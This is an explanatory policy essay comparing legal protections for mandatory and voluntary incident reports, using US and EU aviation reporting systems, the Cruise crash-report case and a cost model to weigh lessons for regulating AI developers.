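# Whether mandatory and voluntary AI incident reports need different legal protections

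## What the protections do, and the two views of why they exist

Incident reporting means sending an account of an accident, failure or near miss (an event that could have caused harm but did not) to a body that can act on it or learn from it. Airlines, hospitals, railways and nuclear plants have long reported incidents to government agencies, and lawmakers are now extending the practice to companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews nine safety-critical US industries and distinguishes two purposes for such systems. One is learning, so that others can avoid repeating a failure. The other is accountability, which means that whoever caused the harm has to correct it or pay for it. Few systems achieve both, because people who expect to be fined for an incident have a reason not to report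 it.

A mandatory report is one the law requires, with a penalty for not filing it, and a voluntary report is one the filer was free not to make. Mandatory duties usually fall on organisations and concern serious harm. US hospitals, for example, must report severe incidents to state agencies. Voluntary channels collect much of the rest, including near misses, which are up to 300 times as frequent as harmful events by one estimate that Wei and Heim cite. A two-tier regime has a mandatory channel for serious incidents and a voluntary channel for the rest. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, favoured a related mix for AI, with mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users.

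Mandatory and voluntary incident reports both record what went wrong. A regulator may then fine the filer based on the report, an injured person may use it as evidence in court, and a journalist may ask the government for a copy. Legislators have created protections against each of these consequences, but they have not agreed on whether mandatory reports should get the same protections as voluntary ones.

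### What each protection blocks

| Protection | What it blocks | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Public-records exemption | Release of a report in government hands to people who request it | The agency's own use of the report; a claimant's demand for the company's copy |
| De-identification | Tracing the report to its source, because the recipient removes names and other identifying details before storing or sharing it | Publication of the account itself |
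| Use bar in lawsuits | Use of the report as evidence by people who sue | Proof of the same facts from logs, witnesses or other documents |
| Use bar in enforcement | Use of the report as evidence by a regulator | A penalty that rests on other evidence |
| Enforcement immunity | The regulator's penalty for the violation that the report reveals | Private lawsuits |
| Protection from retaliation | Dismissal, demotion or other reprisal by an employer | Claims against the employer |

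A law can grant any one of these protections without the others. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001) grants the public-records exemption and little else. Airlines collect data from flight recorders and look for trends under a programme called Flight Operations Quality Assurance. They let FAA staff inspect the results but not take the data away for study, because the Freedom of Information Act, the federal public-records law, might then have obliged the agency to release it. The rule removed that risk. It left enforcement policy to each programme, though the FAA acknowledged that a favourable policy may attract more participants. Several commenters pointed out that the rule did not protect whistleblowers. The FAA replied that a separate statute already forbade airlines and their contractors to retaliate against employees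 who report safety violations to the federal government.

Enforcement immunity goes further than a use bar. Under a use bar, the regulator can't use the report to prove a violation, but it can still impose a fine if other evidence, such as a radar track or a colleague's testimony, proves it. Immunity removes the penalty however the violation is proved, which is roughly what the US Aviation Safety Reporting System offers people who report voluntarily. A safe harbor protects the filer from specified legal consequences if certain conditions are met, so it can include any of the protections above. The term can be ambiguous in AI policy, where Bommasani and colleagues use it for protecting outside researchers who test AI models, as distinct from proposals to protect developers.

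It also matters whom a protection covers. An engineer who reports a fault may lose a job or a licence, while the company may face lawsuits, fines and lost customers. Their interests can conflict, since the engineer's report may be the best evidence against the employer. A use bar on that report shields the employer but does not stop it from dismissing the engineer. De-identification protects the company only if it removes the company's name as well as those of individuals. The FAA removes the names of "persons", a word that in its regulations includes companies, so a de-identified record from an airline names neither the airline nor the crew.

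Most of the evidence on fear of reporting concerns individuals. Wei and Heim cite a survey of healthcare providers in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were safe from legal discovery, the process in which one side in a lawsuit obtains documents from the other. These physicians were predicting their own behavior, and a physician deciding alone is a poor model for a company with a legal department. Wei and Heim found little literature on whether companies under a reporting mandate should be anonymous. In practice, most mandatory systems either name the company publicly or keep its name confidential within the agency.

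### The inducement view and the candor view

The inducement view holds that legal protections exist to encourage reports the law does not compel, so compelled reports do not need them. American aviation law follows this view closely. The governing statute, the U.S. Code's *Protection of voluntarily submitted information* (1996), bars the FAA from disclosing safety or security information only if it is "voluntarily-provided" and the agency's head finds that disclosure would inhibit people from providing that type of information. The current regulation, the eCFR's *What does it mean for the FAA to designate information as protected?*, lists voluntariness first among the findings the agency must make.

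The argument for this wording starts from the principle that government secrecy needs a justification. Congress gave one when it passed the statute, reasoning that the public would lose nothing because the FAA would not have the information without a promise of confidentiality. That justification no longer applies once a law requires the report, because the agency would receive it anyway and secrecy would keep from the public information it could otherwise have had. The penalty for not filing already gives the company a reason to file, so on this view, adding protection would reward the company for obeying the law.

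The candor view holds that compelled reports also need protection, because a duty to file does not make a report complete or frank. The FAA made a similar point in the same rule, after some commenters urged it to compel the information instead of asking for it. It answered that a private company under a reporting rule "tends to report exactly what is required and nothing more". The agency took this as a reason to prefer voluntary programmes in many cases. Supporters of the candor view accept the observation but conclude that if fear leads companies to report only the minimum, the law should reduce that fear. CIRCIA, a US law on cyber incidents, protects the reports it compels.

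The case for candor depends on the filer knowing more about the incident than the regulator does. A legislature can demand answers only to questions it has thought of, and often only the filer knows the most useful parts of a report (why the failure happened, what staff had noticed the week before, how close it came to being worse). A fine for an incomplete report deters only omissions that somebody can detect, and a regulator that does not know these things cannot easily prove that the filer left them out.

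AI developers have so far argued for legal protections mainly for voluntary exchanges. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties or liability, and calls for protections for such sharing. For mandatory incident reports, it asks instead for precise definitions and deadlines that leave time for analysis. The industry's position is therefore fairly close to the inducement view, even though it has an obvious interest in wider protection.

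### What a duty leaves to the filer

Filing means sending the required form by the deadline. Penalties can enforce this fairly well, because an agency can usually tell whether it has received a form for an incident it has heard about. Candor means telling the recipient what the filer knows, including facts that make the filer look bad. Much of this remains up to the filer, starting with whether to look for incidents at all.

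Companies can report only the incidents they detect, and detection costs money. *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) mathematically models a regulator that requires firms to report security breaches, audits them, and fines those with unreported breaches. In principle, the threat of a fine should push firms to invest in detection, since the breaches they miss also go unreported. But an audit can reveal an unreported breach without revealing whether the firm hid it or never knew of it. The regulator therefore has to choose between excusing firms that did not know, which gives them a reason not to look, and punishing honest firms for the limits of their detection tools. Bommasani and colleagues raise the practical side of this problem for AI, saying that reports will be accurate and informative only if the companies that file them have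 the means to monitor for the events in question.

The next step is classification. Every mandatory scheme has a threshold, and the filer is the first to apply it. Wei and Heim describe car manufacturers that denied problems were safety-related under unclear US rules on defect documents. In one case, the manufacturer later recalled vehicles for the problem the regulator had identified. They also cite Kesari's 2023 research on state breach-notification laws. Some of those laws exempted encrypted data, and companies relied on the exemption even when thieves had taken the encryption key too. States that closed the gap saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. That result somewhat supports the inducement view, because the improvement came from better drafting, without any offer of protection to the companies.

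The filer also decides how much to say about what happened and why. The clearest example is Cruise, an operator of driverless cars. On October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The vehicle ran over her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet underneath it as it tried to pull over. According to the *Consent Order*, a September 2024 settlement between Cruise and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a standing order required Cruise to report such a crash within a day and again on the tenth day, with a written description of events before, during and after the crash. Cruise filed both reports but did not mention the dragging until an update on November 3.

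Cruise paid a civil penalty of $1.5 million. In November 2024, it also agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine and accepted responsibility for giving the agency a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). An official from the Transportation Department's inspector general's office called the conduct a "lack of candor".

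The case shows that a company can meet its deadlines and still leave out the most important fact, but it is weaker evidence about what the remedy should be. Cruise gave NHTSA a video that showed the dragging on the same day it filed the first report, and the agency found the omission by watching it. Someone who holds the inducement view can fairly say the system worked, because a reporting duty and independent evidence led to a penalty. The counterargument is that few incidents come with a video. Nobody can say whether a use bar would have changed what Cruise wrote, since it would not have protected the company's reputation. When Cruise reviewed its other reports, it also added detail to four of them, all on low-speed crashes with no severe injury. There was less to hide in those, so habit, as well as fear, may explain some thin reports.

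Timing and the role of lawyers can also make reports thin. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a deadline which assumes a finished analysis of causes will produce premature and unreliable reports, and no legal protection can help a filer report a cause it has not yet found. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) observes that lawyers dominate the response to cyberattacks partly because companies expect them to keep the resulting information confidential. Wei and Heim, who draw on that work, add that firms afraid of litigation may deliberately keep fewer records. If so, fear of liability reduces what the company itself knows about the incident before anyone starts writing the report.

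### What silence costs and what a report costs

An illustrative calculation shows how these incentives combine. Let L be the liability that follows once an incident is known, F the fine for not reporting it, and p the chance that a hidden incident surfaces anyway. Not reporting costs the company p(L + F) on average, while an unprotected report costs L because it makes the incident known. A company that cares only about money therefore reports only if p(L + F) > L, or equivalently F > L(1 − p)/p.

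Suppose L is $20 million and F is $1 million.

| Chance that a hidden incident surfaces (p) | Cost of silence | Cost of an unprotected report | Fine above which reporting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $2.1 million | $20 million | $180 million |
| 0.5 | $10.5 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| 0.9 | $18.9 million | $20 million | $2.2 million |

At p = 0.1 the fine would have to be nine times the liability. A legislature could in theory set such a fine, but the same $180 million would also apply to firms that had failed to notice a breach, which is the problem Laube and Böhme identified. In their model, it may be hard to set sanctions at a level where the reporting law does more good than harm, even on optimistic assumptions about how much the reports help.

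A use bar instead lowers the expected cost of reporting. If q is the chance that liability still follows a protected report, through evidence from elsewhere, the report costs qL instead of L. If the report alerts nobody, q equals p, and at p = 0.1 reporting costs $2 million while silence costs $2.1 million. The $1 million fine, which is far too small without the use bar, is then enough to make reporting less expensive than silence.

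With these figures, though, reporting pays only while q stays below 10.5%, which is a very thin margin. If the report raises the chance of liability from 10% to 20%, because an agency starts asking questions or a claimant learns which logs to demand, it costs $4 million, and reporting then pays only if the fine exceeds $20 million. So a use bar may achieve little if anyone can read the report. It also needs a public-records exemption or some other limit on who learns of the incident.

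For a voluntary report F is zero. Even with a perfect use bar, the company pays pL whether it reports or not, so it has no financial reason to report. A voluntary scheme therefore has to offer something more, such as enforcement immunity, while a mandatory scheme has the fine as an incentive. On this arithmetic the two channels need different protections, but the mandatory one may still need some, depending mostly on p. When p is above about 95%, the $1 million fine is enough without any protection. A crash on a city street may come close to that. For a failure that appears only in a company's internal logs, p will usually be far lower. The same is true of a damaging detail within an incident that is already public, since a company can make the same calculation for a single sentence of its report.

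The model leaves out several influences on reporting. Reporting can damage a company's reputation: Laube and Böhme cite a finding that companies lost on average 2.1% of their market value within two days of announcing a security breach, and a use bar would not prevent that loss. Conscience, by contrast, can lead companies to report even without protection. The FAA acknowledged in 2001 that it had received "quite a bit" of voluntary information over the years with no protection against disclosure, which a company that cared only about money would not have supplied. The people who sign reports also have their own liability to consider, which may differ from the company's. In the Cruise case, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, counted in the company's favour that the employees it held responsible no longer worked there. Finally, the recipient of a report may be able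 to help. An authority that knows of a breach can advise the firm on how to limit the damage and can warn others, and the FAA valued its flight-data programme partly because its experts could work through the data with the airlines' experts.

### What injured people and the public lose

Protection mainly harms people outside the bargain. Someone injured by a product needs to show what happened and what the company knew. A use bar still lets them prove the facts from other sources, but the company may hold all of those sources, and finding them takes money and time that an injured person may not have. Claimants in the United States already face similar obstacles. Wei and Heim note that manufacturers have used broad protective orders and confidential settlements to keep product defects from the public.

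When reports are kept secret, the public loses a way to check the regulator as well as the company. News organisations, including The New York Times, The Washington Post and USA Today, were among those who commented on the FAA's proposal, and some commenters argued that people need to see how the government responds to safety problems. One called it paternalistic to withhold information because the public might misinterpret it. The FAA agreed that the risk of misuse did not in itself justify secrecy, but said that airlines would not hand over the data if they feared misuse. For the same reason, it would not commit to always publishing summaries with the names removed, which it said would probably reduce participation, but it would consider them programme by programme.

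That answer is much weaker for a compelled report, since the company has no right to refuse. Its defenders have to argue that the protected report would contain enough extra information to make up for what the public can no longer see. They also have to account for deterrence. Wei and Heim report Kesari's finding that where a law made companies report cyber incidents to the state's attorney general, consumer complaints about identity theft fell by an average of 10.1%. One possible reason is that companies became more careful. If they did so because they could be held liable for what they reported, a protection that removed that liability would lose some of the benefit.

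## The US Aviation Safety Reporting System: immunity in return for voluntary reports

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects voluntary reports of mistakes and hazards from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others. It was created in response to a crash on December 1, 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

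The FAA started a reporting programme in April 1975 and promised immunity to people who used it. Earlier immunity programmes had covered only near midair collisions. The pilots' union was sceptical and wanted a third party to process the reports and keep them confidential, according to the FAA chronology quoted in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007). The FAA came to agree. The NASA paper *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* explains that the agency realised its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme. It therefore asked NASA, a research organisation with no power to penalise anyone, to run it. NASA began taking reports on April 15, 1976, and the FAA continued to fund the programme and grant immunity.

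The FAA had already offered immunity, so the main change in 1976 was that NASA read the reports instead. The FAA could promise not to use a report as evidence, but if its inspectors had read an admission, they would still have known where to look for other evidence. Sending the reports to NASA kept those admissions from them. In its first quarter of operation, ASRS received 1,464 reports and issued 130 bulletins about possible hazards, according to a NASA memorandum by Billings. The FAA and others replied to 108 of the bulletins and were acting on 70.

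### One report, from filing to the public database

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot, describes a typical case in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* (2026), an article about a proposed exchange for reports of AI failures. In California, he flew through a corner of Class B airspace, the zone around the busiest airports, without the required clearance. Another radio call had drowned out the words that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear", and he thought he had permission. No harm resulted, but he had broken a rule, and he reported it to NASA.

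A pilot in his position today fills in a form online or on paper. An identification strip at the top holds the pilot's name and contact details, and the account of the event goes below it. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen the report within five working days. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, and one of them may telephone the pilot to clarify a point. If the report reveals an urgent hazard, the analysts send an alert without names to whoever can fix it.

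NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the pilot, keeping no copy. Analysts delete anything else that could identify the pilot or other people in the account. They even replace the airport's name with "ZZZ", according to *Safety through confidentiality* by AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. Analysts combine several reports of one event into a single record, and NASA destroys the originals. Fewer than 20% of reports reach the public database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

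NASA no longer knows who filed the report once it returns the identification strip, and the pilot has the only proof of filing. The pilot can therefore stay anonymous unless the FAA opens a case, and can then produce the strip to claim immunity.

These protections do not cover reports of crimes or accidents, which NASA forwards with the names left in. It sends reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents.

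### What the FAA promises not to do

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* bars the FAA from using a report filed with NASA, "or information derived therefrom", in any enforcement action, except where the information concerns an accident or a crime. Without the words about derived information, an inspector could read the report, request the radar recording it mentioned, and use that recording to prove the violation.

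The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), an advisory circular, adds that the agency will not ask NASA for the reports and that NASA will not release them. The FAA still acts on violations it learns about in other ways, such as from a controller who saw an aircraft like Accascina's cross the boundary.

The waiver of penalties deals with this situation. The FAA regards filing a report as a sign of a "constructive attitude", and it will not fine the filer or suspend their certificate (the American term for a licence) if they meet these conditions:

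- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competency.
- No FAA enforcement action has found the person in violation during the five years before the event.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

The FAA may still formally find that the pilot broke the rule. That finding disqualifies the pilot from another waiver for violations in the next five years, although they can keep filing reports.

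Applied to an airspace violation like Accascina's, the rules produce these results:

| Situation | Can the FAA use the NASA report? | Can the FAA fine or suspend the pilot? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the pilot knows, and files a report | No | No, because it has no evidence |
| A controller tells the FAA; the pilot filed on day 3 and has a clean record | No | No, but it may find a violation |
| A controller tells the FAA; the pilot filed on day 15 | No | Yes, on the controller's evidence |
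| The pilot entered deliberately, and filed on day 3 | No, unless it was a crime | Yes, on other evidence |
| The pilot hit another aircraft and people died | Yes | Yes |

The bar on using reports in enforcement is a regulation, but the waiver of penalties is in a circular that the FAA describes as lacking the force of law. The agency could presumably narrow the waiver more easily.

### When the law requires a report

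If an aircraft has an accident, its operator must notify the NTSB immediately. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* defines an accident as an event that kills or seriously injures someone or substantially damages the aircraft. Operators must also give immediate notice of certain listed serious incidents, such as in-flight fires and flight control failures. The notice must name the pilot in command if the operator has that information. Within 10 days of an accident, the operator must also file a written report, and every crew member who is physically able must attach a statement of the facts as they saw them. For a listed incident, the operator files a written report only if the NTSB asks for one.

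These rules do not offer a waiver, a bar on using the report, or de-identification, and filing with NASA does not replace the required report. European aviation law, by contrast, gives mandatory and voluntary reports the same protection.

Some events lead to both mandatory and voluntary reports. If an airliner strays onto a runway and another crew has to brake hard to avoid a collision, the airline must notify the NTSB, and its report is unprotected. The pilot may also file a voluntary, protected report with NASA and can still qualify for the waiver, which excludes accidents but not serious incidents.

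In the U.S. Code's *Discovery and use of cockpit and surface vehicle recordings and transcripts*, Congress prohibits the use of any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a civil action for damages. In *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech.*, a federal court in Washington state struck both an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*.

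The restriction applies to the NTSB's own report, which contains its view of the probable cause, but not to the investigators' factual reports. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* distinguishes the two, and the NTSB does not object to the use of the factual reports. An injured passenger therefore can't show a jury the NTSB's conclusion, but can use the facts its investigators gathered and hire an expert to draw a conclusion from them.

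The statute also refers only to reports "of the Board", meaning the NTSB. Its wording does not cover the operator's own report or the crew's statements, and does not limit FAA penalties, so it does little to make the people who file mandatory reports more candid. Cockpit recordings have stronger protection. A party to a lawsuit can obtain one only if a judge reviews it privately and decides the party needs it for a fair trial, and the judge must then restrict its use to that case.

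### Why the public-records exemption covers only voluntary information

Part 193, the FAA's rule on public disclosure, exempts only voluntarily submitted information from release. Congress reasoned that the agency would not otherwise have this information. The FAA added that it would rather receive information "with no strings attached" and would use the exemption only when that appeared to be the only way to get valuable information. Reports already required by law don't meet this condition, because the FAA can get them without the exemption.

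The definition of "voluntary" excludes anything a company submits to comply with a regulation, even if the regulation gives it several ways to comply. One lawyer worried that the rule would make it harder for people suing over aircraft accidents to get data on how the FAA had approved a design. The FAA replied that manufacturers submit such data to show that they comply with its rules, so the exemption would not apply.

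The exemption also covers only the report, not the event it describes. If the FAA learns of an airspace violation both from a controller and through a protected programme, only the report made through the programme is exempt. The FAA says that it may still disclose protected information to correct a hazard that nobody has fixed or to carry out a criminal investigation, and that a court can order disclosure in a lawsuit.

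Congress has since made an exception that fits the inducement view badly. Many aviation companies run a safety management system, an organised process for finding and controlling hazards. The U.S. Code's *Limitation on disclosure of safety information*, as amended in 2020 and 2024, prevents the FAA from releasing information that companies submit in connection with such a system, "including a system required by regulation". If companies have to run the system anyway, it is hard to see what secrecy induces them to do. The candor view explains the exception more easily, because a regulator can require a company to keep a list of hazards but can't easily tell whether the list is frank. The exception only blocks public release, though. It does not stop the FAA from using the information to impose a penalty, and it allows the agency to publish a version without names.

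### What the number of reports can and can't show

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days. It received 106,087 in 2023, and NASA says it now generally receives more than 10,000 a month and has received more than 2.3 million in total. AIN (2025), an aviation news outlet, gives an average of 11,000 a month for 2025. ASRS received 8,846 reports in February 2026, including 4,695 from airline and air-taxi pilots, 1,418 from other civilian pilots, 1,302 from flight attendants and 260 from mechanics.

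These numbers show that many people in aviation are willing to report their mistakes, and that the system has kept their trust for half a century. They are weaker evidence of the waiver's effect, because most reports now arrive indirectly. In a September 2025 statement supporting its request to keep collecting the reports, NASA expected about 126,000 ASRS reports a year. Airlines would forward 107,100, or 85%, from their own reporting systems, and people would file the other 18,900 or so directly with NASA.

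Many airline employees report through the Aviation Safety Action Program. A committee of representatives from the FAA, the employer and usually a union reviews each report. If they agree to accept it, the FAA generally takes no action against the employee, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. An employee may report this way to get that protection, and the copy that goes to NASA takes no extra effort. Employees use this program even though the FAA helps review the reports, so people will accept arrangements other than an independent recipient.

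ASRS report totals do not measure how often incidents happen, because several people may report the same event and other events may go unreported. Between 2019 and 2020, intake fell by 39%, from 107,879 to 65,656, but airlines also flew far less during the pandemic. ACSF, which tracks reports from another safety programme, faced a similar problem when those reports declined during 2025. According to AIN, ACSF suggested that safety might have improved, but cautioned that employees might just have been reporting less.

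The number of reports is also a poor measure of candor. NASA acknowledges in *ASRS Database Online* that it does not verify the reports, so a count can't show what filers left out. How people use the reports is somewhat better evidence, because it shows that at least some contain enough detail to act on. ASRS has issued more than 8,150 alerts. After a 2023 alert about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles International Airport, the airport said it would enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway edge.

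This evidence does not show how much the same people would have reported without protection. NASA expects "a significant loss of safety data" if the protections are removed. That is a forecast by the organisation that runs the system, though NASA has long experience with the people who file reports.

### Do pilots file reports as insurance?

AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports* acknowledges that pilots often file to obtain the waiver. A sceptic could call this an easy form of insurance, since a pilot who suspects that a controller noticed a mistake can send in a form and keep the strip in case the FAA calls.

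Air Facts Journal partly answers this by noting that the FAA never receives the report and, when it does investigate, usually has other information about the incident. Under the waiver, the FAA therefore gives up a penalty it might otherwise have imposed, but the violation is no harder to detect. In return, NASA gets an explanation of the mistake that a radar track can't supply. The waiver may weaken deterrence, since the prospect of a suspension might make pilots more careful. The FAA limits this effect by excluding deliberate violations and people with a recent violation on record.

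The waiver is also worth more to a pilot when the FAA is more likely to learn of the mistake from someone else. Suppose a suspension would cost a pilot who qualifies for the waiver $10,000 in lost pay. If there is a 50% chance that the FAA finds out from someone else, filing a report saves the pilot $5,000 on average. If the chance is 1%, it saves $100. Fear of penalties therefore can't explain many reports of mistakes that only the pilot could have noticed. Those reports depend more on conscience and on trust that NASA will keep the pilot's name secret.

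Justin Philip Flores, a reader who commented on Accascina's article, argued that air traffic controllers can see what aircraft are doing without a report, whereas an oversight body that relies on AI companies to volunteer evidence has no similar leverage. A promise to waive penalties gives a company little reason to report if it doesn't expect anyone to find out.

A weakness in the reply to the insurance objection is that pilots get the waiver by filing on time and the FAA never reads their accounts, so a vague report brings the same immunity as a thorough one. But pilots also have little reason to lie, because nothing they admit to NASA about an ordinary violation can lead to a penalty.

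### Immunity for individuals, not companies

The reports come from people and "not business entities", in NASA's words, and the FAA wrote the waiver for individuals. It protects a pilot's certificate and spares the pilot a fine, but the FAA can still fine an airline for its own violation if it learns of the violation from another source. The bar on using reports applies only to FAA enforcement, so it does not prevent private lawsuits against the pilot or the airline, although a report without names is of little use to a plaintiff.

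Companies seeking lenient treatment use separate programmes. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016) covers manufacturers that disclose their own apparent violations, and airlines have a similar programme. In 2012, Congress ordered the FAA to tighten the airline programme. Inspectors must now verify that the airline is correcting the underlying causes of the violation. They must also confirm that neither the airline nor an inspector has previously identified a violation with the same root causes, and a supervisor must approve the disclosure. None of these requirements applies to a pilot who reports to ASRS, and who may have no power to change the procedure or equipment that contributed to the mistake. An AI law that gave companies the pilots' waiver without requiring them to fix the problem would be more lenient than the rules for aviation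 companies.

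## European aviation: the same protection for mandatory and voluntary reports

American pilots get protection for reports they choose to make. In the European Union (EU), *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* requires pilots to report serious hazards and protects those reports in the same way as voluntary ones. It has applied in every member state since November 15, 2015, and covers accidents, near misses, and defects that could endanger an aircraft if not corrected.

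### Who has to report, and by when

Article 4 of the regulation places a duty on individuals as well as their employers. Individuals must report events in listed categories that may pose a significant risk to safety, such as near collisions, structural defects and the incapacitation of a crew member. This applies to captains, air traffic controllers, people who design, build or maintain aircraft, airport safety staff, and ground crews who fuel, load, de-ice or tow aircraft.

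Each person has 72 hours after learning of an event to report it, normally to their employer. The employer then has 72 hours to send the details to the national aviation authority, or to the EU's aviation safety agency if that agency certified the employer. An authority may therefore wait six days for a first account. If the employer's analysis identifies a safety risk, the employer must send any preliminary findings and its planned remedy within 30 days of the employee's report. Final findings are normally due within three months. People can file the first report before anyone knows the cause, which avoids the premature analysis that the Frontier Model Forum fears from short deadlines.

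The European Union regulation also lists fields that every mandatory report must contain, including a narrative. If the reporter or the company has not supplied the information for a field, the national authority or the EU agency may enter "unknown", although it should avoid this where possible. The content of a mandatory report therefore still depends on what the reporter and the company choose to disclose.

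Article 5 sets up the voluntary channel, which covers events outside the mandatory categories, reports from people who have no duty to report, and anything the reporter considers a hazard. A captain might use it to warn that two taxiway signs are easy to confuse, even though nobody has taken a wrong turn. Employers must forward voluntary reports that may reveal a safety risk, and a member state may require them to forward every voluntary report.

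A report can therefore be voluntary for the employee who writes it and mandatory for the company that passes it on. Because both kinds of report get the same protection, no one has to decide which of these two steps determines how the report is protected. The regulation also allows authorities to keep both kinds in a single system.

### Who may see the reports and what they may do with them

Article 15 bars member states, the EU agency and aviation organisations from using information on occurrences, or making it available, to attribute blame or liability. They may use it only to maintain or improve safety. Authorities must also keep individuals' names and addresses out of their databases.

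National authorities send the reports to a central European database, which safety regulators and accident investigators can search in full. Other "interested parties" can ask for extracts. The European Union's list of these parties includes manufacturers, airlines, airports, researchers and individual pilots, but not journalists or injured passengers. Anyone who receives an extract may use it only for the purpose they gave, and may not disclose it without consent. Each member state publishes an annual safety review for the public, with combined, anonymised figures.

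For the central database, this amounts to a strong public-records exemption that covers mandatory reports, which the American rule deliberately excludes. For reports held at the national level, the regulation requires confidentiality "in accordance with" national law, and under its preamble, freedom-of-information rules should take the need for confidentiality into account. The protection may therefore vary between countries.

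### Limits on penalties and reprisals

Article 16 contains three protections. The first, a form of enforcement immunity, forbids member states to start proceedings over an unpremeditated or inadvertent breach of the law if they know of it only because someone reported it under the regulation. National criminal law takes precedence over this immunity. The second, a use bar, means that in disciplinary or administrative proceedings, nobody may use information in a report against the person who filed it or anyone mentioned in it. The third forbids employers to treat employees or contractors badly because of what a report contained.

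Suppose a pilot enters restricted airspace by mistake and reports it on time. The European Union rules produce these results:

| Who wants to act | What they can do |
|---|---|
| The aviation authority, which knows of the event only from reports | It can't start proceedings, unless national criminal law provides otherwise |
| The aviation authority, which also received a complaint from the public | It can start proceedings, but can't use the report against the pilot |
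| The airline, relying on the report | It can't dismiss or otherwise penalise the pilot |
| The aviation authority, which believes the pilot is unsafe | It can take any action necessary for safety |
| A criminal prosecutor | National law decides |
| An injured person who sues | National law decides |

The immunity is narrower than the American waiver in one respect, because it ends if the authority learns of the breach in some other way. But controllers in Europe must also report, and their reports count as reports under the regulation, so a pilot mentioned in a controller's report has the same protection as a pilot who reports.

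The preamble adds that a person who had a duty to report the same event, and intentionally did not, should lose the protection and face a penalty. So a pilot who expects the controller to report still has a reason to file.

Member states may extend the bar on using reports to civil or criminal cases. Where they have not, national law governs an injured passenger's right to sue, although the regulation's ban on releasing information to attribute liability could make the report itself hard to obtain.

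To enforce these protections, each organisation must adopt internal rules after consulting staff representatives. Each member state must designate a body that employees can complain to, and must not let anyone punish them for complaining.

### Just culture and its exceptions

The regulation calls its approach "just culture". This means that people are not punished for actions or decisions in keeping with their training and experience, but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated. EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organisation that coordinates European air traffic management, already used almost the same definition. Its guidance, *Establishment of 'Just Culture' Principles in ATM Safety Data Reporting and Assessment* (2006), rejects a complete amnesty because employees would not find it credible.

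The psychologist James Reason, whose work shaped the idea, argued that organisations could draw this line and still protect most reports. In his foreword to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide from the industry and government network GAIN, he wrote that, as a general indication, aviation organisations that had tried this judged only about 10% of the actions contributing to bad events to be culpable.

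The EU regulation withdraws all three protections in two situations. One is wilful misconduct. The other has several elements, which must all be present:

- The person showed a "manifest, severe and serious disregard" of an obvious risk.
- The person also failed profoundly in their professional responsibility to take the care that the situation evidently required.
- This caused foreseeable damage to people or property, or seriously compromised aviation safety.

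Ordinary carelessness does not meet this test. A mechanic who misreads a torque setting at the end of a night shift keeps the protection, even if the mistake is serious. A mechanic who signs for an inspection knowing that nobody did it would probably lose the protection. The case is harder when a mechanic skips a check that everyone on the shift skips, because it is debatable whether the risk was still "obvious" to that person. EUROCONTROL describes routine violations of this kind, in which people break rules because they consider them irrelevant or no longer notice the danger.

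That uncertainty matters because the mechanic has to decide whether to report before anyone has ruled on the question. New Zealand had a related problem, according to GAIN. Its aviation authority could not use mandatory reports for prosecution except in special circumstances, such as when someone had supplied false information or caused "unnecessary danger". It chose to treat only recklessness as causing such danger. But the authority believed many people still hesitated to report because the country's aviation statute penalised carelessness, even though its own enforcement policy was more lenient.

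Unlike the American waiver, European protection does not exclude accidents or require a clean record over the previous five years. This follows from the duty to report. If the law compels a captain to report an accident, excluding accidents would remove protection from the reports that expose the captain to the most serious consequences.

### How much protection the company gets

Most of the protection is for individuals. The European Union regulation defines a "reporter" as a natural person, which excludes companies, and it bans reprisals only against employees and contractors. Removing identifying details from the national databases does little for an airline, because authorities delete people's names but the mandatory fields include the aircraft's operator and registration. A stricter process, which the regulation calls "anonymisation", also removes company names, but it applies only to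 some of the information that the authorities pass on to others.

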